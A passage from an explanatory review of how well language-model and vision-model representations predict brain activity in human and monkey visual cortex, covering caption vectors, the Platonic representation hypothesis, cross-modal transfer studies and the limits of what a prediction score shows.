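Bavaresco and colleagues compared their caption vectors with image features from two vision models, ResNet-50 and ViT. They used three versions of each model: one trained on images alone, one on images with category labels, and one on images with captions, as CLIP is. The best caption vectors predicted activity in the face, body and place areas almost as well as the best image features did. With RSA, the two did about equally well.

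Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested more models on four people's responses to 1,000 pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They used 13 vision models trained on images alone, 16 text-only language models, and 10 vision models trained on images and captions together. The language models received five captions for each picture. The table gives the average score for each group of models.

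| Region | Images only | Text only | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |

In higher visual cortex, the language models did almost as well as the vision models, but in early visual cortex they scored only about half as high. Since the same vectors were used in both regions, this difference shows that the language models' success in the higher areas does not come merely from having many numbers to fit.

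Models with similar scores can still explain different parts of the variance. Conwell and colleagues divided up the variance in human higher visual cortex that the best vision model, the best language model and recordings from monkeys together explained. The vision model alone accounted for 18.4% of this variance, and the language model alone for 14.6%. The vision model contributed more towards the back of the brain, and the language model contributed more further forward and on the side, particularly in EBA. This fits McMahon and colleagues' finding that verbs matter on the side of the brain.

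### CLIP and the effect of captions on vision models

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet and the text-only model BERT. They concluded that training on a large, varied set of images with language produces better models of higher visual cortex. But CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of images, while standard versions of ResNet learned from only about one million. CLIP's advantage could come from the number and variety of its images as well as from their captions.

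Conwell and colleagues found that, on average, vision models trained with captions did no better than those trained on images alone. This counts against a large general benefit from captions, but the two groups of models also differed in other ways. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* that a closer match between CLIP and the brain is hard to interpret because nobody fully understands what such networks compute. They therefore combined the model comparisons with evidence from people with brain lesions.

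Doerig and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison by training their own networks. Ten networks learned to predict the MPNet vector of a photograph's captions from the photograph alone, and ten others with the same structure learned to predict its category labels. The networks in each group started from different random weights. Both groups learned from the same 48,236 COCO pictures, none of which the participants had seen in the scanner.

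The networks trained to produce caption vectors matched activity in higher visual cortex significantly better than those trained on categories. The result also held for ResNet-50, a different kind of network. Category labels could be recovered about equally well from both the caption-trained and category-trained networks, but the category-trained networks contained less of the information in the caption vectors. Learning to predict captions therefore seems to preserve category information and add information that helps predict brain activity.

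The caption-trained networks also matched the brain better than the caption vectors they had learned to produce. Their input is the photograph, so they can retain details that the captions may not mention, such as an object's position. They did significantly better than all 13 other vision models tested, including CLIP, in two of the three groups of higher areas, and better than all but one in the third.

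This is striking because most of the other models had learned from at least a million pictures. However, the networks' success also drew on data beyond the 48,236 pictures, since MPNet had already learned from a great deal of text and its developers had tuned it on COCO captions. The comparison also used RSA, which does not reweight features. A model such as CLIP may contain relevant information that a fitted encoding model could use better.

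### Combining a vision network with a language model

If a language model adds to what a vision model predicts, combining the two should improve the score. The EEG study tested this with recordings from ten people who viewed 16,740 THINGS photographs. It used an object-recognition network and a language model that received GPT-4V's detailed descriptions of the photographs. The 200 test photographs showed concepts absent from the fitting set.

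The combined model predicted the recordings better than either model alone, and better than CLIP. The vision network's predictions were most accurate 110 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, and the language model's after 365 milliseconds. Giving the language model descriptions of the wrong photographs removed the improvement, so the gain did not come merely from adding more numbers. Adding category labels or nouns to the vision network also improved its predictions, but less than adding full descriptions did. Adjectives helped too, but verbs did not, perhaps because most of the photographs show a single object rather than an action.

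The language model's measured contribution in such a study depends on which vision network it is compared with. GPT-4V received the photographs, so its descriptions can include visual details that the object-recognition network misses, such as a snowman's scarf and buttons or the waves behind a dog. If these details improve the prediction, the improvement counts as a contribution of language, even though a better vision network might have supplied the same information. The study also found improvements with several other vision networks, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a weakness in one of them.

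## What a successful prediction says about shared representations

A prediction score can support several claims about what a language model and visual cortex have in common, some much better than others. The table lists five of these claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Shared information: the region carries information that the text vector also carries | Better-than-chance predictions for held-out concepts |
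| Shared similarities: both treat the same concepts as alike | A match between the two sets of dissimilarities, without fitted weights |
| Shared dimensions: the same properties, such as size or being alive, organise the concepts in both | A match property by property, with predictions that work in both directions |
| Shared computation: both reach their representations by the same steps | A match between intermediate stages, and similar effects when researchers disturb them |
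| Learnability: a system can learn human-like concepts from text alone | Human-like organisation and behaviour in a text-only model, even for properties that text describes poorly |

A language model could learn human-like concepts from text and still process them in a way that no brain does.

Two representations can have the same similarities between items but different dimensions. For example, we can place a mouse, an elephant, a thimble and a bus at the corners of a square, with size on the horizontal axis and being alive on the vertical axis. Rotating the square by 45 degrees leaves every distance unchanged, but each axis now mixes size with being alive. RSA would find a perfect match between the two arrangements, and ridge regression would predict a voxel equally well from either.

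Xu and colleagues' encoding result directly supports the claim that the vectors and visual cortex share information. Their odd-one-out test adds evidence of shared similarities between concepts, but this evidence is behavioural rather than neural, and the model's weakness on colour means that the dimensions match only in part. They conclude that the brain results support the "biological plausibility" of the vectors, which is reasonable if it means that visual cortex carries some of the same information. The experiment did not test whether the brain derives concepts as LLaMA3-70B does, because it compared only one layer of the model with the brain, not the steps leading up to that layer. Xu and colleagues also point out that the model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

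The paper's boldest claim, that human-like concepts can emerge without grounding, belongs in the last row of the table. A more careful claim elsewhere in the paper, that "critical aspects" of human concepts can be learned from language, fits the evidence better. LLaMA3-70B's training text was written mostly by sighted people, so its results show how much of their knowledge a learner can pick up second-hand, not what language could teach if nobody had ever seen a hammer.

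Doerig and colleagues have more direct evidence for shared similarities, because RSA also matched their caption vectors to the brain. They propose that the visual system transforms visual input, step by step, into a format that caption vectors can approximate. Their networks learned such a transformation from photographs, and learning it improved the match with the brain. But different steps could lead to a similar result, so this is weak evidence for shared computation. They state that they are not claiming that visual representations have syntax, or that caption vectors account for everything in the brain's responses.

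### What a linear map can hide

An encoding model can succeed by using only a small part of a vector. Suppose a region's noise-free responses depend only on whether an object is alive, and a vector contains ten unrelated numbers, one of which records this. The vector then predicts the region's responses perfectly. In the reverse direction, the responses predict that one number perfectly and the other nine not at all, so the average score across the ten numbers is 10%.

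Researchers can therefore learn more by predicting in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes one way to do this with neuron recordings. Ridge regression first predicts each neuron from the model's units, then each unit from the neurons, with a correction for unreliable responses. The researchers label the 20% of units that the neurons predict best "common" and the 20% they predict worst "unique", then repeat the analysis with each group. Researchers could use the same procedure to find which of the 8,192 numbers in a LLaMA3-70B vector have a counterpart in visual cortex. With fMRI, however, voxels might predict a number poorly only because they are too noisy or too coarse.

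Doerig and colleagues also tested the reverse direction by fitting a linear model that predicts a scene's caption vector from brain activity. They then searched 3.1 million captions for the one whose vector was closest to the prediction. These captions often described the scene well and were not simply copies of the nearest caption in the training data. This is evidence that the brain responses contain much of the information in the caption vectors. However, as with other decoders tested on this dataset, similar scenes in the training set may have helped.

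Another approach restricts the map between model and brain. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) first looks for the strictest class of functions that can still accurately predict one animal's responses from another's in the same brain area. It then uses only functions from this class to predict brain responses from the model and model responses from the brain. A model passes if these predictions are as accurate as those between two animals of the species. This is a much stricter test than whether some weighted sum of thousands of numbers can predict a voxel.

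Flexible fitting can also make different models predict brain activity about equally well. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models from several families, including small and large versions of GPT-2, and found no strong differences in how well the models predicted brain activity. They attribute this to their fitting procedure, which chose the best layer for each model and tuned the penalty separately in every round. But larger models also did no better than smaller ones in RSA, which has no weights to tune.

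If many models can reach the same score, we cannot use it to tell which of them works most like a brain. This is a serious problem for claims about computation. It is less of a problem for claims about shared information, because if many models trained on text learn the same broad facts about objects, they should all predict the responses that depend on those facts.

### Agreement because the world is the same

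Dogs and cats have similar bodies, move in similar ways and live in the same homes. People therefore write about them in similar terms, and photographs of them evoke similar responses in visual cortex. Doerig and colleagues suggest that language vectors predict brain activity because text and vision both reflect such regularities of the world.

Whether this undermines the idea of a shared representation depends on what each system represents. If two surveyors independently map a town's streets, their maps will be similar because both represent the same streets. But a map of the streets may also match a map of the rents, because the centre has both the densest streets and the highest rents. If shared image features explain the V1 result, language vectors and V1 match in this second way, since the vectors represent kinds of object while V1 represents textures and edges.

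In 2024, Huh and colleagues generalised the first possibility as the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Xu and colleagues present their results as consistent with this hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports it, reporting that vision and language models converge on common semantics that reflect subtle distinctions in human judgements.

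The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, Huh and colleagues found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Random lists would score about 0.01, and stronger language models tended to score higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that a collection of 1,024 image-caption pairs can reveal only coarse agreement between models. If it contains only a few cars, those cars will be the neighbours of any other car in both the vision model and the language model. In a much larger collection, the closest item may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. When the researchers searched 15 million pairs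 instead of 1,024, the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable for models trained on the same kind of data, so enlarging the collection does not automatically lower it. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the items within each category differently.

The THINGS recordings have the same weakness. They cover only 720 concepts, so a concept such as "hammer" has few close neighbours, and the vectors can predict brain activity well without capturing the finer differences between tools. A set with many kinds of hammer, mallet and axe would be a harder test of whether similarities between the vectors match similarities between brain responses.

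Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raised a different problem, which is that some similarity measures rise with network size even without real alignment. According to Koepke and colleagues, correcting for this removed most of the evidence for global convergence but left the overlap between neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the dispute by ranking the possible criteria for agreement. The hypothesis is that representations agree fully, which is the top criterion, but the evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which ranks near the bottom.

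The newest results are more favorable to the hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. On Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, the language models' overlap with DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on a general-knowledge test. The correlation was 0.66 on detailed human-written captions, and still 0.59 after another model had shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with overlap, so overlap seems to be related more to knowledge about the world than to general ability.

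Herbst and colleagues also measured how much vision and language models share. The overlap could exceed 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for models trained on the same kind of data. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120. But each comparison used 1,024 pairs, so the results do not resolve the objection about coarse categories. They are consistent with vision and text sharing a limited set of broad distinctions, which an encoding model can easily pick out of a long vector.

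### The same pictures shown to monkeys

If the memory task in the Natural Scenes Dataset led participants to caption the scenes silently, caption vectors would predict brain activity partly because the brain was producing captions. Conwell and colleagues tested this possibility with macaques, which have no language. They showed six monkeys the same 1,000 pictures they had used to compare models on the human data. They recorded from electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex of five monkeys, the macaque counterpart of the higher visual areas, and in V1 of the sixth.

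Text-only models had an average score of 0.338 in monkey inferotemporal cortex, almost the same as their 0.332 in human higher visual cortex. They predicted monkey V1 poorly, scoring 0.107, and also did poorly in human early visual cortex. The language models that best predicted human responses also tended to best predict monkey responses, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

The researchers also found that the monkey recordings shared 67% of the explained variance in human higher visual cortex with the best vision model, the best language model or both. That total consists of 46.6% common to all three, 12.1% to only the monkeys and the language model, and 8.3% to only the monkeys and the vision model.

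These results show that text vectors can predict visual cortex activity even in a brain without language. Silently captioning the images cannot explain the monkey scores, and it is probably not the main reason for the similar human scores. Conwell and colleagues conclude that language reflects the statistical structure of the visual world and that high-level vision learns that structure too.

The comparison leaves open whether language affects human vision. Text-only models reached 91% of the vision models' score in humans but only 77% in monkeys, and the language model explained some variance in human cortex that neither the vision model nor the monkey recordings did. Language could contribute to both differences, but so could the methods. fMRI may pick up later feedback, while the main monkey analysis covered only the first 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The monkey electrodes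 also sampled only a small part of the cortex, so some of the variance that seems uniquely human may also exist in monkeys.

The monkey result also weakens the case for shared concepts. The monkeys had seen far fewer kinds of scene than the human participants, and presumably didn't know what surfboards or toasters are for. If text vectors still predict their responses, a similar score in people does not by itself show that the region represents such knowledge, because visual differences between kinds of object may be enough to produce that score.

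Language appears to matter for at least one kind of knowledge in human visual cortex. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, a 2025 study of 33 stroke patients, examined the nerve fibres connecting a language region in the anterior temporal lobe with the visual cortex on the underside of the brain. Damage to this connection affected how strongly visual cortex represented the typical colours of objects, as well as patients' scores on tests of that knowledge. Damage to early visual pathways did not explain the effect. This finding is compatible with the monkey data, because a region could learn to distinguish kinds of object from vision alone and still depend on language for some facts about them.

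### Whether the brain uses the information

A region can carry information that the rest of the brain never uses. Suppose responses in PPA differ slightly between hammers and saws because the photographs have different backgrounds. An encoding model could use this difference even if no other brain region did and it had no effect on how the person recognises or uses a tool. To show that the difference affects behaviour, researchers would have to alter the activity and observe a change in behaviour. The stroke study comes closer to such a test than any encoding model does, but it covers only colour, and natural lesions rarely damage just one connection.

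The evidence that these representations have causal effects is stronger for the model than for the brain. In the follow-up to their brain study, Xu and colleagues altered the model's hidden states along the directions that separate concepts, and this changed its answers. No comparable experiment has altered the matching patterns in a participant's visual cortex.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to a related step in the reasoning about Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's developers reported that its internal representations became more aligned with human brain activity after this training. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against reverse inference, which here means inferring a shared mental process from a match with brain activity. They call such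 a match "correlational and level-ambiguous", because it may arise when a model and a person receive similar descriptions and tasks, even if they process them differently.

They support the argument with their own experiment, in which models without Centaur's extra training also aligned closely with human brain activity. The extra training was therefore not necessary for the match. The alignment could still be meaningful, though, because all the models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing and it could reflect knowledge they all gained from that text.

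Da Pelo and colleagues' objection applies to any reading of "biological plausibility" that involves shared mechanisms, although they do not discuss studies of visual cortex. The objection is much weaker against the claim of shared information, because a correlation on held-out concepts is the right kind of evidence for that claim.

### From stories to films

If a brain region represents the concept of a dog and not just the sight of one, it should respond in a related way when someone hears about a dog. Tang, Du and colleagues tested this in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers* (2023) by fitting an encoding model to brain responses to one medium and using it to predict responses to the other. Five people listened to about two hours of stories with their eyes closed and watched about two hours of silent film clips.

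1. Compute a vector for each word of the stories, together with its surrounding words, using BridgeTower, a model trained on images and captions.
2. Fit each voxel's weights to the responses to the stories.
3. Compute vectors for the film frames with the same model, and use a separate set of captioned photographs to convert them into the format of the word vectors.
4. Predict the responses to the films with the weights from the stories, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.

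In many parietal, temporal and frontal regions, weights fitted to the stories predicted the film responses, often almost as well as weights fitted to other films. In visual cortex, the correlations were negative. Voxels there that responded strongly to seeing something tended to respond weakly to hearing about it.

Noise would have given correlations around zero, so the reversal seems to be real. The researchers used other films to identify the voxels with reversed responses. When they flipped the sign of those voxels' weights, the average correlation across the whole cortex rose from 0.0053 to 0.0230. Both numbers are small because many cortical voxels respond to neither stories nor films, and because the participants saw each film only once.

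This limits what we can conclude from Xu and colleagues' success in visual cortex, but it does not contradict their result, because they fitted their weights to responses to pictures. Text vectors can predict how a visual area responds to pictures of dogs even if the area does not respond in the same way when the concept is presented through sound.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the dimensions behind the successful transfer. They reduced the story model's weights to ten main components and compared each component's distribution across the cortex in the story and film models. In voxels where both models worked well, three of the ten matched significantly. The strongest component separates people and social interactions from places and objects. The shared representation again seems to consist of a few broad distinctions.

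BridgeTower was trained on both images and text, so its training might have created the link between words and images. To check, the researchers used a separate language model and vision model, connected only by a linear map fitted to captioned photographs. The average correlation from stories to films was 0.0219, almost as high as BridgeTower's 0.0230.

### One concept in words and pictures

Ryskina and colleagues looked for voxels that respond to a concept in the same way in different formats. They used recordings from 17 people who saw 180 concepts in sentences, in clouds of related words and as pictures. For each voxel, they calculated

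$$C = \frac{1}{3}\left(r_{\text{sentence, picture}} + r_{\text{sentence, cloud}} + r_{\text{cloud, picture}}\right)$$

where each *r* is the correlation, across the 180 concepts, between the voxel's average responses in two formats. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats has a high *C*.

Across 360 cortical areas, models predicted responses to sentences much better in areas that were more consistent across formats, with a correlation of 0.79. For pictures, the correlation was only 0.17. Models predicted many visual areas' responses to pictures well even though those areas were not consistent across formats. A high prediction score in visual cortex is therefore poor evidence that an area represents a concept independently of how it is presented.

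One consistent region lay on the underside of the brain, near the areas for high-level vision. Within it, the models predicted the more consistent voxels better, regardless of how strongly those voxels responded to language. This is the best evidence that part of the visual system shares conceptual information with language models. But every picture appeared with its concept written beside it, and participants had to think about the word's meaning. Reading the same word in all three formats could have produced some of the consistency. Repeating the experiment with unlabelled pictures would remove this explanation.

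In *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual test by using vision models to predict activity in language areas. They used an image generator to produce up to 100 pictures for each sentence that participants had read, then put the pictures through vision models and averaged the resulting vectors. With one picture per sentence, the vision models predicted brain activity less well than the language models did, but with many pictures they improved substantially and sometimes outperformed some of the language models.

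Averaging probably helps because no single picture captures a whole sentence, and each adds details that aren't in the sentence. The image generator was trained on captioned pictures, so its images may reflect some knowledge of language. That cannot be the whole explanation, because vision models also predicted responses to captions using the original COCO photographs. Text vectors can therefore predict activity in visual areas, and image vectors can predict activity in language areas. These results support the idea that the representations share information, though a common cause in the world could explain both.

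### Pictures that separate a concept from its companions

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, so anyone relying on it risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. Philosophers call one form of this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes seen at dusk, we can't tell from its correlation with dogs whether it represents dogs or anything that looks like a dog.

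Experimenters can address the problem by changing the pictures. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called BrainTRACE that does this for 260 concepts. To find voxels that respond to surfing, for example, it generates pictures of surfers, edits some of them to remove the surfing, and generates pictures of related things such as waves and beaches. A model fitted to data from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset then predicts each voxel's response to all these pictures. A voxel counts as specific only if its predicted response to surfing exceeds its predicted response to the most confusing alternatives.

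The researchers located a region for each concept in one participant by the usual method of looking for voxels that respond strongly to the concept. In 73.4% of cases, the region did not respond specifically to that concept. A region previously reported to represent surfing seemed to respond to water, people or body posture instead.

When the system chose voxels by specificity from the start, it confirmed regions for 38.7% of the concepts, wrongly accepted regions for 23% and rejected the rest. Even then, more than a third of the regions it accepted failed on new pictures. The system did well on established categories. Of the 100 voxels it ranked highest for each category, 99% lay in the known areas for bodies, 90% for faces and 74% for places.

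Most of these responses are predictions from a model, not measurements. Golbari and colleagues checked some of the results against real recordings, but for many concepts the dataset contains few suitable pictures. The system can also test only the alternatives its language model suggests.

Nobody has yet tested the LLaMA3-70B vectors this way, but the test would suit them well. Researchers could edit the hammer out of a picture of a workbench, or replace a sofa with a bathtub and leave the rest of the living room unchanged, then scan people as they look at both versions. If the vectors predict the response to the object, predictions for "sofa" should fit responses to the original picture better than responses to the edited one. If they fit both equally well, they are probably predicting the response to the living room.

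### Meaning that people share with one another

Two people can understand each other because their concepts are similar enough, and language models could also be held to that standard. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record one person telling eight stories and 22 others listening to them. MEG tracks the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, millisecond by millisecond. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 766 verbs and nouns in the stories on ten properties, such as emotion, movement and being alive.

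Hong and colleagues used these ratings to estimate the part of the speaker's brain activity related to each property, then predicted the listeners' activity from that part. Both human and language-model ratings improved the predictions beyond what the sound of the speech could explain. The larger models came closer to the human pattern. The biggest remaining differences were in properties related to being alive, emotion and social content.

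The property-by-property comparison tests for shared dimensions more directly than a single overall score would, and it shows that the models share some dimensions more fully than others. However, the study used the models' ratings instead of their internal vectors, and it examined speech and language areas instead of visual cortex. The gap for living things may not carry over to the LLaMA3-70B vectors, which clearly separate animals from artificial objects. The same method could be applied to vision by having people and models rate the THINGS objects on each property and testing which ratings predict the responses that participants have in common.
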